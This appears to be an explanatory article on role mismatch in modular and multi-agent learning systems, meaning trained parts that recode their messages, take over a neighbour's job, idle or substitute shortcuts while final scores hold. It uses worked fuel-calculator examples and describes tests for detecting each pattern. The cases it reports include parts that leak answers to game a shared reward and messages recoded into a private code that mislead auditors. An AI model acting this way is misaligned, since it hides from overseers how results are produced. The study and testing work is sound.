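# When the plan is right but the parts do other jobs: role mismatch in modular, hierarchical and multi-agent learning systems

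## What it means for a part to do the wrong job

Many learning systems consist of several trained parts, each assigned a job by a designer before training. A planner breaks a problem into steps and an executor carries them out. A retriever fetches documents and a reader answers from them. In games and robotics, a manager sets goals and a worker pursues them. Role mismatch occurs when a part does a job other than the one it was assigned. The system may still produce good results, so people who look only at the results can miss the mismatch.

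Suppose two language models (programs that generate text), a planner and an executor, are asked how many ways the letters of "ellipse" can be arranged. The planner should send the executor a method, such as counting the letters, noting the repeats and applying the formula. Instead, it sends the whole calculation, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, and the executor copies 1,260 into the answer box. The answer is correct, and splitting planning from execution is sensible, but the planner has done the executor's job, and a line of code that copies a number could replace the executor.

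*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in ReMA, an existing system in which a "meta-thinking" agent plans and a "reasoning" agent computes. Before training on mathematics problems, both agents contributed substantially. After training, the reasoning agent often summarised or copied the planner's text, or returned a blank, and the planner produced almost the entire solution. On the "ellipse" question itself, the planner overlooked the second E and computed 2,520, which is wrong. The reasoning agent replied with nothing, then gave 2,520 as the final answer. Yet the score on a standard set of 500 problems fell only from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, a difference of three problems, and nobody could tell from that change that the reasoning agent was contributing so little.

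### Parts, fixed plans and roles

A part, or module, is a learned component with its own place in a fixed architecture. It need not have its own parameters. In ReMA, for example, a single model serves as both parts under different instructions. In their survey *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) distinguish modules from routing, the rule that determines which modules handle a given input. Some systems learn the routing. When it is fixed, the designer assumes that each module's speciality and the combination of modules each task requires are known in advance.

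The fixed plan is the set of steps, and the connections between them, into which the designer divides a task. Training can change what happens inside each step, but not the steps themselves or how they are connected.

A role is the function that the designer intends a part to carry out. Sometimes only a name expresses the role, such as the label "red_light" on one output of a driving system. In teams of language models, an instruction usually expresses it. For example, the planner's prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) includes the line "You are a PLANNER, not an implementer" and forbids the planner to execute the task. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, call a set of such instructions a role contract. Some clauses require a function and others prohibit one, and the prohibitions make the contract a division of labour. Because the contract is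 prose given to a language model, the team is not guaranteed to work as specified.

Role mismatch means that a part's actual function differs from its role, no matter when the difference arose. The definition refers to function because a part can fit the form of its role and still do another part's work. Yang and colleagues built a version of their team in which the planner's message format had no field for a final answer, so the planner could not state one. A judge still found no real division of labour in 7 to 19 per cent of first rounds, depending on the model.

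Role fidelity is the degree to which a part's behaviour matches its role, as measured by a stated test. The test must be stated because two reasonable tests of the same part can give different results. For example, the planner just described would have scored perfectly on a check for stated answers.

### How training reaches the parts

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. These parameters define a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Many systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Training uses this estimate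 to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The value function is also a part with its own role, and it can end up computing something other than future reward.

End-to-end training adjusts all the parts together to improve one measure of the whole system's result. Often that measure is a terminal reward, which scores only the final result. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which the reward is 1 if the submitted answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no pressure on the reasoning text before the answer. The paper studies single models. In a system with several parts, the reward also doesn't score the messages between parts or which part did what.

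Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained teams of language models this way, giving every role the same reward for the final answer. A part that wrote a wrong or unfinished answer therefore still earned full reward whenever the team's final answer was right. Under the same rule, an executor that copies a correct answer earns as much as one that works it out.

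### Four patterns of mismatch

In recoding, the parts keep their share of the work but exchange messages in a private code. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) describes a game in which an instructor sees a shape and sends a message, and an executor presses a button. The pair can earn full reward even if "push red" means that the executor should press the blue button. The code causes problems when a person reads the messages or when someone connects an executor that follows ordinary English. Recoding does not require words. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) suggests, without testing it, that a vision module trained jointly with a controller could come to output whatever coordinates make the controller succeed, instead of the positions of objects.

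In takeover, one part does work assigned to another, as when a module meant to split a question into sub-questions writes the answer into them. The displaced part does not necessarily stop working. Yang and colleagues deleted the role instructions from teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, but kept the speaking order and the budget. The share of first rounds in which all three agents gave a final answer of their own rose from at most 12 per cent to at least 85 per cent. Part of this rise is an artefact, because the replacement prompt asked every agent for its current answer. With two of the three models, the planner now wrote out full solutions and the executor repeated the work. The accuracy of the team's first answer did not fall, which shows how little that score reveals about who did the work.

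A part idles when it contributes little or nothing to the result. The blank replies in ReMA are the clearest example. Idling often accompanies takeover. It can also happen to a part that works well. For example, a retriever may find the right passage every time and still have no influence if the reader answers from what it memorised in training.

Such a reader would be a case of substitution, in which a part learns a different and often simpler function that scores as well as its role would. In one of Zeng and colleagues' workflows, an evaluator was supposed to judge answers and return the faulty ones, but it learned mainly to return answers that had run into the length limit. A fixed rule, "retry if cut off", performed about as well as the trained evaluator in the two larger of three model sizes. At the smallest size, under the same reward, the rule did worse than the trained evaluator,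 whose text often stated the answer itself, which is closer to takeover. Zeng and colleagues do not treat the evaluator's behaviour as a fault, and on mathematics this workflow, with separately trained roles, gained more than the others they tried. The behaviour counts as a mismatch if the designer wanted the evaluator to catch wrong answers.

These patterns can occur together. In the "ellipse" example, the planner took over and the executor idled, so a full description of the system needs both terms.

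### What role mismatch is not

A system can fail because its fixed plan is wrong. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, distinguish an agent that departs from its plan from one that follows a plan poorly suited to the task. In the second case every part may be doing its job, and the remedy is a different plan, since better supervision would only make the parts follow the bad plan more closely.

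Doing the wrong job is also different from doing the right job badly. In the failed "ellipse" transcript, overlooking the second E was a counting mistake, whereas the executor's blank reply was no attempt at all. An incompetent part's errors are still related to its task. A poor letter-counter will tend to give larger numbers for longer words, unlike a part that ignores the word. More training at counting should help the poor counter but may do nothing for the part that ignores the word. If a part is bad enough at its job, though, it becomes hard to tell from one that is doing a different job.

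One cannot infer a role mismatch from a wrong final answer, or rule one out from a right answer. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, note that a message can be factually correct and still come from an agent whose role gave it no authority to produce it. A team can also perform worse because it keeps to its roles. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an outside evaluator told the team whether a submitted answer was right. With one of the models, teams with roles corrected 22 per cent of their wrong first answers on competition mathematics, while teams without roles corrected 61 per cent. The reviewer, following its role, kept withholding answers from submission, so the team received less feedback from the evaluator. When the experimenters kept the role prompts but forced a submission in every round, the correction rate rose from 20 to 61 per cent on a subset of 400 problems. This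 was a single exploratory run, but it suggests that the approval step caused most of the drop in corrections. Role fidelity is therefore worth measuring alongside performance, but not as a substitute for it.

### Why the parts matter when the whole succeeds

Role mismatch may do no harm in a system that only meets the kind of problem it trained on and is only needed for its answers. But people usually divide systems into parts for other reasons too. Pfeiffer and colleagues list the ability to recombine modules for new tasks and to update one without disturbing the rest, and both depend on each module doing the job it is labelled with. An executor that has learned to read instructions in a code shared only with its original instructor will not work with a new one, and a planner that does all the work itself saves no money when someone connects a cheaper executor. Auditing suffers as well,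 because an inspector who reads the messages between parts will get a false picture of how the system reached its answer. The most serious harm comes when conditions change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with a fixed rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its vision network can switch on "red_light" for both and never make a wrong decision. If the car is then given a rule that it may proceed in an emergency when there is no pedestrian, it will drive on when a person is in front of it, because the network switches on "red_light" for the person and leaves "pedestrian" off.

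### Two uses of "role drift"

Two papers from 2026 use the term "role drift" differently. Cao and colleagues use it for an effect of training, in which a module's behaviour moves away from its assigned role while the system's final accuracy holds steady or improves. Maliha and colleagues use it for a breach of the role contract in a single turn of a conversation, such as when a verifier begins to plan or a retriever asserts conclusions its evidence does not support. The model's parameters do not change in this second case. Maliha and colleagues suspect that an agent begins to imitate the planning and checking of the agents around it because its own role prompt makes up a shrinking share of what it reads as the conversation grows. Correcting the first kind of drift requires changing the training, and correcting the second requires inspecting messages before the other agents act on them.

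From here on, role drift means that a part's function moves away from its role over time, with "in training" or "during a run" added where the difference matters. A single out-of-role message is a mismatch in that turn, and it is also drift if the agent had kept to its role before. The narrower terms "semantic drift", in Jacob and colleagues, and "language drift", in Sullivan and Koller, concern what messages or reasoning text mean and how far they depart from ordinary language, not changes in which part does the work.

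Drift, unlike mismatch, also requires a starting point. Cao and colleagues use a module's behaviour before reinforcement learning as their reference and penalise departures from it, after checking that the role prompt has the intended effect on the untrained system. The check is necessary because a part already doing the wrong job before training could keep doing it throughout training without drifting.

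## Working out what the training leaves open

A designer can often work out, before any training, which wrong jobs the score would accept. Take two learned parts in a row. Part f receives an input x and sends f(x) to part g, whose output g(f(x)) is the system's answer. Let h be any invertible function, which means that another function, written h⁻¹, exactly undoes it. Now replace f with a part that computes h(f(x)), and replace g with a part that applies h⁻¹ to whatever it receives and then does what g did. The new system's answer is

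g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x)),

which is the old answer for every possible input. A score that depends only on the answer is therefore the same for both systems, and more data will not separate them. The argument has one condition, which is that each part must be able to learn its altered function. A flexible neural network usually can when h is simple.

Recoding is the obvious case, with h as the private code. If g is invertible, h can also be g itself, and the result is takeover, in which the first part computes the whole answer and the second part copies it. Takeover is possible even when g is not invertible, because a first part that computes g(f(x)), followed by a part that copies, always reproduces the original answers. In the "ellipse" example, many methods lead to 1,260, so nobody could work out the method from the number, but the planner could still send it.

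### A fuel calculator

Suppose a system estimates how many litres of fuel a car needs for a trip measured in miles. Part A should convert miles to kilometres by multiplying by 1.609, and Part B should convert kilometres to litres by multiplying by 0.07. Each part learns a single number, and training compares only the final estimate in litres with the true figure. Here are four systems that training could produce, with their results for a trip of 100 miles.

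| What the parts do | A | B | A's message | Litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does its own job | 1.609 | 0.07 | 160.9 | 11.263 |
| A sends half the kilometres, B doubles its rate | 0.8045 | 0.14 | 80.45 | 11.263 |
| A does everything, B copies | 0.11263 | 1 | 11.263 | 11.263 |
| A copies, B does everything | 1 | 0.11263 | 100 | 11.263 |

In all four, A × B = 0.11263, and the score can establish only this product. More trips do not help, since every trip gives the same equation in two unknowns. The difference appears when someone uses a part elsewhere. If the B that learned 0.14 receives true kilometres from a new A, its estimate for the 100 miles doubles to 22.526 litres.

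Suppose the system has a second task, predicting the toll for the trip, which a new part C computes from A's message. The true toll is 0.10 per kilometre, or 16.09 for 100 miles. If C is learned as well, training requires A × B = 0.11263 and A × C = 0.1609, which makes two equations in three unknowns. Halving A and doubling both B and C still fits perfectly. The second task does prevent B and C from both copying A's message, because A would have to equal both 0.11263 and 0.1609. But A can still do B's job and send litres, with C computing the toll at about 1.43 per litre.

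If the designer instead fixes C at 0.10, A has to be 1.609 and B has to be 0.07. An A of 0.8045 would now produce a toll of 8.045, so training would correct it. This works only if the fixed value is right. If the designer sets C to 0.12 by mistake, training settles on an A of about 1.341 and a B of about 0.084, which give perfect scores on both tasks even though neither learned part does its job.

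Much larger systems have the same leftover freedom. Schug et al. (2024), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, prove that a learner can identify modules from demonstrations of many tasks, without seeing every combination of modules, but only up to a linear transformation. When each part learns one number, this transformation is the common rescaling of A, B and C. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports such rescaling in trained networks, whose modules learned the correct nonlinear functions "up to scaling".

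### Parts that can do more than their roles need

A and B can go wrong in few ways because each can only multiply by a constant. Most learned parts have far more capacity, and many also receive information that their role does not require. Glasmachers (2017) pointed out in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that the structure of a network only suggests the roles of its modules, and nothing makes a module fulfil its role or keep to it.

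Suppose the litres in the fuel calculator equal the kilometres times (0.07 + 0.0001 × the load in kilograms), and the designer wants B to account for the load. If A also receives the load and is flexible enough to use it, A can calculate the litres and leave B to copy the result. If A receives only the miles, it cannot finish the calculation. A 100-mile trip needs 11.263 litres with an empty car and 14.481 with 200 kilograms on board, but A's message is the same for both, so B has to adjust for the load. Hiding the load therefore stops A from taking over B's work, but A can still recode its message by sending half the kilometres, or pass the miles on unchanged and leave B to do A's job of converting them.

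In one of the language-model pipelines that Cao and colleagues trained, the decomposer has this kind of surplus. Its job is to split a question into sub-questions for a solver to answer, but it also reads the passages that contain the answer, and it has 7 billion parameters to the solver's 0.5 billion. Cao and colleagues chose a weak solver partly because people do pair capable planners with cheap executors, and partly to increase the pressure on the decomposer to take over the solver's job.

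A system with the right number of modules can still have surplus capacity. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated data from a known set of rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers, and built systems with exactly one module per rule. Training decided which module handled which rule. In one of their examples, a module never became active and another covered two rules, since each module had the capacity for more than one. Fixing the assignment in advance would have prevented that failure, but it would not have stopped a module from learning the wrong function for the inputs it received. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* makes the same distinction for architectures built to combine modules, whose design guarantees that the modules combine but not that they specialise.

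### What narrows the choice, and what it costs

In the toll example, a fixed neighbour determined what A had to learn because different distances always gave different tolls. Marconato and colleagues show that this property matters in general. Their systems apply a fixed rule to features that a learned part recognises, as in the car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, p and q, coded as 1 and 0. If the rule is 2p + q, the four combinations give four different answers, so a system that always answers correctly must have recognised the features correctly. If the rule is "p or q", three combinations give the same answer, so the learned part can confuse those three and the system will still answer correctly.

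The possible confusions can be counted. Each group of M combinations that share an answer multiplies the number of acceptable ways to map true features to recognised ones by M to the power M. The "or" rule therefore allows 27 mappings, of which 26 are wrong, even if the training data include every combination. Exclusive-or allows 15 wrong mappings. The counts grow so fast with the number of features that Marconato and colleagues recommend approximating them with software, which a designer can run before choosing an architecture. The drawback of a fixed neighbour is that someone must know its function in advance, and training can no longer improve it or repair its errors.

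Narrow interfaces limit how much of another part's work a message can carry. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how narrow an interface must be for the parts to specialise. They connected two networks of 25 neurons each and showed each network its own handwritten digit. To solve the task, each network had to recognise its digit and learn from its neighbour whether the other digit was odd or even, which is about one bit of information. The networks specialised only weakly in their own digits even with fewer than about one in nine of the possible links between them, a level that counts as highly modular on a standard measure. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no links remained, and accuracy fell as the links became sparser. Narrowing also does little to prevent recoding. The parts of the fuel calculator exchange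 a single number, but that number can still be in any unit.

A more direct way to keep a part from taking over other parts' jobs is to restrict what it receives or what it can compute. *Automatically Composing Representation Transformations as a Means for Generalization* (2018) recommends hiding the overall task from the modules and limiting the class of functions they can learn. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, giving two networks separate inputs strongly favoured specialisation. When both networks saw both digits, they specialised only when each was too small to recognise two digits by itself.

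Choosing the right size for a part is hard, however. *Modular connectivity* describes networks in which separate blocks feed a set of shared layers. When the blocks were too shallow, the shared layers did some of the nonlinear processing intended for the blocks. Shrinking a part so that it cannot do its neighbour's job can therefore leave it unable to do all of its own, and the neighbour may take over the rest. Separating inputs is also difficult in practice. Marconato and colleagues note that to process each object in a street scene separately, a system needs either hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which are seldom available, or an object detector, which makes mistakes. Some parts also need the information that a designer would like to hide from them. For example, a decomposer that cannot see the passages may ask for facts they do not contain.

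Reuse across tasks works by adding equations, as the toll did, and the choice of task matters. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a network that reads pictures of digits and passes its readings to a fixed rule that adds them. Suppose the training set has only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network can read the pictures of 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and get both sums right. Adding the task of deciding whether the first digit is larger rules out this reading, but still allows 1, 4, 3 and 6. Adding the product instead works better, but a network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Marconato and colleagues are therefore not quite right that, for these two examples, only the correct reading survives. Using the sum, product and comparison together leaves only the correct reading. So does adding two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and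 5 + 3 = 8, with no extra task, because the first fixes the reading of 5 and the others follow. Each extra task needs its own labels, and it is easy to misjudge which readings a task excludes.

Reuse can also make a part less dependent on one partner. In *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer* (2016), each task and each robot has its own module, and the system combines them as needed. A task module that must work with several robots cannot rely on the peculiarities of one. Jacob and colleagues train instructors on several tasks at once for a similar reason. However, the messages between the robot and task modules are still in a learned code, so a person would learn nothing from reading them.

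Direct supervision gives a part its own target. One odometer reading, 160.9 kilometres for 100 miles, would be enough to train A, which learns only one number. A more flexible part needs many more labels. In the worst case, according to Marconato and colleagues, someone must label every combination of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Another model can supply the labels with little human effort but will get some wrong. In the results Marconato and colleagues collect, no remedy tried on the driving task, including labels for individual features, prevented every shortcut. Some parts don't need human labels. A predictor inside an agent, for example, can learn from its own prediction errors while another part learns from reward.

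Glasmachers notes that every step of end-to-end training serves the final goal, whereas a separate target for a module may have little to do with the task. But end-to-end training can also take far more computation. In one experiment, Glasmachers used it on a chain of tiny networks, each of which should output whichever of ten symbols it received. One such network is easy to train, but each one added to the chain multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five in the chain, eight runs out of ten had failed to solve the task after a billion gradient calculations. A chain in which one network scrambles the symbols and the next unscrambles them would also get a good final score, even though neither network does its intended job.

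### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this situation a general name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on fresh data from the same source. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which is literally the case in the fuel calculator.

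To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The models in each set differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters. Their ordinary test scores were nearly equal, but they differed from one another on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. This variation matters because if the training data had favoured a wrong solution, all the models should have had the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues contrast their result with cases of that kind, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the labels, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse.

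Role mismatch only partly fits this account. D'Amour and colleagues' models behaved differently from one another when the inputs changed. The four fuel calculators give the same answer for every trip, so no stress test of the whole system could distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires reading A's message or swapping a part.

Cao and colleagues relate their own findings to underspecification, but the decomposer's case looks like a con­flict rather than a tie.

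With a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour, the system answered 29.7 per cent of questions correctly. Without the penalty, the decomposer wrote answers into its sub-questions and the system reached 55.0 per cent, so the reward favoured leaking. Leaking also at least doubled in all three runs, each with a different seed. In the other pipeline, where a reader should answer from a retrieved passage, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 6.7 percentage points, so the two solutions were much closer to equal. D'Amour and colleagues found that when many solutions score equally well, requiring the right behaviour need not lower test scores. But where a part earns more reward by doing the wrong job, a remedy that holds it to its role will reduce accuracy.

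### Why training tends to take the quick route

When several solutions score equally well, the training procedure still ends at one of them. Gradient training changes each parameter according to how much a small change would improve the score at that moment, without taking into account which roles the parts will end up with.

In the fuel calculator, the push on each of A and B is proportional to the current value of the other. Suppose training starts with A = 1 and B = 0. Changing A has no effect while B is zero, but raising B reduces the error at once, so B does nearly all the learning. Once the error is gone, nothing pushes A to change. With very small steps, training ends at A ≈ 1.006 and B ≈ 0.112, so A passes on the miles almost unchanged and B does both conversions. If training starts with A = 0 and B = 1 instead, A ends up doing both conversions.

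Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove the rule behind these numbers for a broad class of networks. With infinitesimal steps, the difference between the squared sizes of successive layers stays constant. In the calculator that difference is A² − B², so parts that both start at small positive values finish almost equal, at about 0.336 each. A's message for 100 miles is then 33.6, which is neither kilometres nor litres. The starting values determine which solution training reaches, and the names of the parts have no effect on it.

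Reinforcement learning adds a further reason, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the system tries. Before training, 14 per cent of the sub-questions from Cao and colleagues' decomposer already contained the answer. Even a weak solver can copy the answer, so these sub-questions earned reward straight away. A better, abstract sub-question earns no reward until the solver can answer it.

This is a tendency, and nobody has proved it for systems like these. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives the nearest theory, for networks that are linear apart from gates that switch pathways on and off. It shows that learning there behaves like a race between pathways, biased towards representations that several pathways share. That bias should help a part like A, which is supposed to serve both fuel and tolls, but it may work against parts that are supposed to stay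 different. The exact solutions cover only certain cases, and language models trained by reward are very different from those cases.

Shortcuts can also take hold late or gradually. In the decomposer pipeline, the share of leaking sub-questions tripled in a single pass through the training data, but only after the fourth pass. The reader in the other pipeline drifted gradually from the start. Sometimes the easy solution is the intended one. In *Modular connectivity*, blocks that were deep enough did take on the nonlinear operations, although the shared layers could have done them. Marconato and colleagues likewise stress that shortcuts are possible but not inevitable, while noting that researchers have found them in many standard benchmarks. The benefit of keeping parts to separate jobs also varies with the task. Mittal and colleagues found that specialisation improved performance considerably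 when the data followed many rules and made little difference when there were few.

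## Testing whether a part does its job

To tell the four fuel calculators apart, someone has to read a message or exchange a part. In any test of a part's role, the tester likewise either observes what the part produces or changes something and records what follows. Each test misses at least one of the four patterns, so a tester usually needs more than one test.

### Writing the role as a testable statement

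A name such as "reader" is too vague to test. A testable role specifies how the part's output must depend on its input, what information the part may use, and what its output must not contain. For example, a tester might require a reader that answers yes-or-no questions to give the answer the passage implies, take facts only from the passage, and give no answer when the passage leaves the question open.

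Writing this down can expose a decision that nobody has made, such as whether the reader should use an out-of-date passage or the correct fact it has learned. Cao and colleagues treat this as a deployment decision because the data cannot settle it. A designer who wants people to be able to correct the system by editing its documents has to choose the passage.

Checking for content that a part should not produce needs the same care. Cao and colleagues counted the sub-questions that contained the correct answer's name to find out whether their decomposer was giving away answers. If the answer is Paris, this count misses "the city with the Eiffel Tower". It also includes sub-questions that have to mention Paris because the original question did. Someone should therefore read a sample by hand.

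The tester should choose the pass mark before seeing any results, and should run every test on the system as it was before training to get a baseline for measuring drift.

### Comparing outputs with labels

The simplest test is to compare a part's output with the correct output. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) did this for networks that answer a question by running a short program of learned modules, such as "find the dogs", "keep the black ones" and "count". Annotators recorded the correct output of each module for 536 questions about images and 215 about text. For the images, they drew boxes around the right objects, and a module scored well if it picked out those objects and no others. The researchers supplied the correct program each time so that a badly chosen program would not lower the modules' scores.

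This test can detect takeover and substitution. In one example, the network correctly rejected the claim that all the dogs in a picture were black, but its "find the dogs" module had missed a dog because it had begun to do the filtering as well. A low score does not show which pattern is present, because a recoded part fails almost completely even if it does all its work, and an incompetent part fails too. A high score can also mislead, because the part may have used forbidden information or the next part may ignore its output.

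When a part outputs a long list of numbers that nobody can label directly, researchers often train a small classifier to predict a property from those numbers, such as how many objects are in a picture. They call this classifier a probe, but we call it a "probing classifier" here because "probe" already has a wider meaning. Its evidence is correlational, so it can show that the information is present but not that the system uses it.

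In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a small network in which one unit holds information that the network doesn't use. The network adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the third, and another holds the total. The output depends only on the unit that holds the total. A probing classifier can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit has no effect on the output.

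To find out whether a trained network uses a piece of information, someone has to change that information and check whether the output changes, because a classifier may be able to read information that the network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), classifiers recovered linguistic properties with up to about 80 per cent accuracy from models whose training task did not require those properties. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count from the positions representing the objects, but replacing the contents of those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the prediction even though classifiers could recover little about the count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a powerful enough classifier can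 even score well by exploiting noise.

### Changing an input that should matter

An intervention test changes something and records the effect. To test the reader, the tester rewrites the passage so that it implies the opposite answer. If a ferry timetable lists a Sunday service, the rewrite omits it, and the reader's answer to "Can I cross on Sunday?" should change from yes to no. This test detects substitution, such as a reader that answers from memory. Cao and colleagues used it to show that their reader followed the passage much less after training than before.

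Changing an input that should not matter is equally useful. In the fuel calculator, A's message should stay the same when only the car's load changes. If the message changes, A is using information that belongs to B's job, which suggests takeover.

Suppose a tester rewrites the passages for 200 yes-or-no questions, and the trained reader gives the new answer to 130 of them, a rate of 0.65. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval is

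0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200),

or about 0.58 to 0.72. If half of the new answers are yes and half are no, a reader that guesses will score about 0.5. The interval lies above that, so the passage has some influence. But if the designer had set a pass mark of 0.85, the reader has clearly failed.

A reader that scores 65 per cent may be using the passage for far fewer of the questions, because it can also give the new answer without it. If it follows the passage for a share s of the questions and guesses at the rest, then s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.65, and s is 0.30. If it instead answers the rest from memory, and its memory is right about the original facts 60 per cent of the time, it will give the new answer to 40 per cent of those questions by being wrong. Then s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.65, and s is about 0.42. The tester can remove much of this uncertainty by also asking every question with its original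 passage, and counting only the pairs in which both answers are right. A reader that ignores the passage and always answers the same question in the same way will then score zero.

The comparison with the untrained system matters just as much. Suppose that before training the reader followed 176 of the same 200 rewritten passages, or 0.88. After training it stopped following 54 of these and began to follow 8 others, for a total of 130, or 0.65. The drop is 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.16 to 0.30, so the reader has drifted in training. If it had followed 128 before training, its final score would be just as poor, but there would be no evidence of drift. If it had followed 104, training would have brought it closer to its role.

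These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from randomness in training. Another training run might produce a reader that scores 0.80, so supporting a claim about the training method requires several runs.

The test can mislead if the rewriting is careless. If a passage drops Sunday from the timetable but still mentions "our popular Sunday crossing", the question has no clear answer. A reader can also score well by using a superficial cue, such as answering no whenever the passage contains "not". Rewriting some passages without negative words would expose this.

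### Removing the part, or trying a simple rule

The most direct test for idling is to remove a part and measure how the score changes. The result depends on what the rest of the system receives in its place. In the "ellipse" example, deleting the executor would leave the answer box empty and reduce the score to zero, but replacing it with a line of code that copies its input would leave the score unchanged and reveal the idling.

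A small drop in performance is also ambiguous, because other components can sometimes make up for a missing one. Retraining the system after removing a part is a different test, because the remaining parts can learn new jobs. Subramanian and colleagues consider a program that finds all the touchdowns in a match report and then selects the longest. Without the selection module, "find the touchdowns" has to learn to return only the longest. If the retrained system scores well, the remaining parts can do the missing work, but they may not have been doing it before.

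Removing an input has similar limits as a test. When Cao and colleagues took the passages away from their decomposer and solver, accuracy was 5 per cent in the system that had drifted from its roles and 8 per cent in the one they had kept to them. Both systems needed the passages, so the result does not show whether the decomposer was copying answers from them or using them to write proper sub-questions.

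Another test compares a part with a simple rule that might explain its behaviour, as with the copying line of code. This is the best test for substitution. Similar scores, such as those of Zeng and colleagues' evaluator and the rule "retry if cut off", are weak evidence, since the two could send back different answers and still do equally well overall. The tester should look for cases where the role and the rule disagree. An evaluator doing its job would send back a complete but wrong answer and accept a correct one with its last sentence missing, while the rule would do the reverse. If the part matches neither, it may be following a rule that nobody has thought of.

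### Using a trusted reference or a fresh system

A tester can also replace a part with a trusted reference, such as a person or a program known to be correct. If the final score rises, the original part was probably doing its job badly. If the score falls, the remaining parts depend on something other than correct output. If the score stays the same, either the original part was as good as the reference or the rest of the system doesn't use the part's output.

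A transplant instead moves the learned part into a system whose other parts the tester trusts or has trained separately. In a system of two parts, replacing B with a reference is the same as transplanting A. The table gives the results for a 100-mile trip, where the correct answer is 11.263 litres.

| What the learned parts do | Reference A, learned B | Learned A, reference B | A replaced by copying | B replaced by copying |
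|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does its own job | 11.263 | 11.263 | 7 | 160.9 |
| A sends half the kilometres, B doubles its rate | 22.526 | 5.632 | 14 | 80.45 |
| A does everything, B copies | 160.9 | 0.788 | 100 | 11.263 |
| A copies, B does everything | 18.122 | 7 | 11.263 | 100 |

The only parts that work with a reference partner are those that do their own jobs. The columns for copying show which part is idle in each of the last two systems, because replacing that part with a copier changes nothing.

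The natural test for recoding is to transplant a part from one trained system into another. Cooperating parts need a consistent format for their messages. The essay *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* illustrates this with a customer who orders sculptures from an artist by number, so "1" must mean the same sculpture every time. Training a customer and an artist together encourages this consistency, but another pair may number the sculptures differently. An artist moved between two such pairs will make the wrong sculptures.

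A transplant can also succeed when a part is not doing its job. A planner that writes "the answer is 1,260" will work with almost any executor, because the executor only has to copy the answer. In this case, it is more informative to transplant the executor and pair it with a planner that sends only the method. A new partner may also have learned the same code as the old one, particularly if both started from the same model, so the safest partner is one that has never been trained with the system.

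### Telling recoding from takeover

A failed transplant shows that a part depends on its old partner, but not why. In the table, the A that sends half the kilometres and the A that sends litres both give wrong answers with the reference B. Someone who didn't already know what the messages meant could not tell from 5.632 and 0.788 which A had recoded its message and which had taken over B's job.

The tester can tell them apart by keeping the original parts together and swapping messages between two runs. Suppose, as before, that the litres equal the kilometres times (0.07 + 0.0001 × the load in kilograms), and that both parts receive the load. A 100-mile trip in an empty car and a 70-mile trip with a 300-kilogram load both need 11.263 litres. The tester runs the 70-mile trip but gives B the message that A sent for the 100-mile trip.

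If the message represents distance, B should multiply 160.9 kilometres by the rate for a loaded car, 0.10, and answer 16.09 litres. A faithful pair gives this answer. The recoded pair also passes, because A's message is 80.45 and B's doubled rate is 0.20. The takeover fails because A's message is 11.263, which already includes the wrong load, and B copies it.

The two trips must differ in something that only B should use. If both cars had been empty, the takeover would also have passed, because copying the litres for 100 miles would have given the predicted answer. The exchange also fails to detect an A that passes on the miles unchanged, since miles are another code for distance, but replacing A with a copier does detect this.

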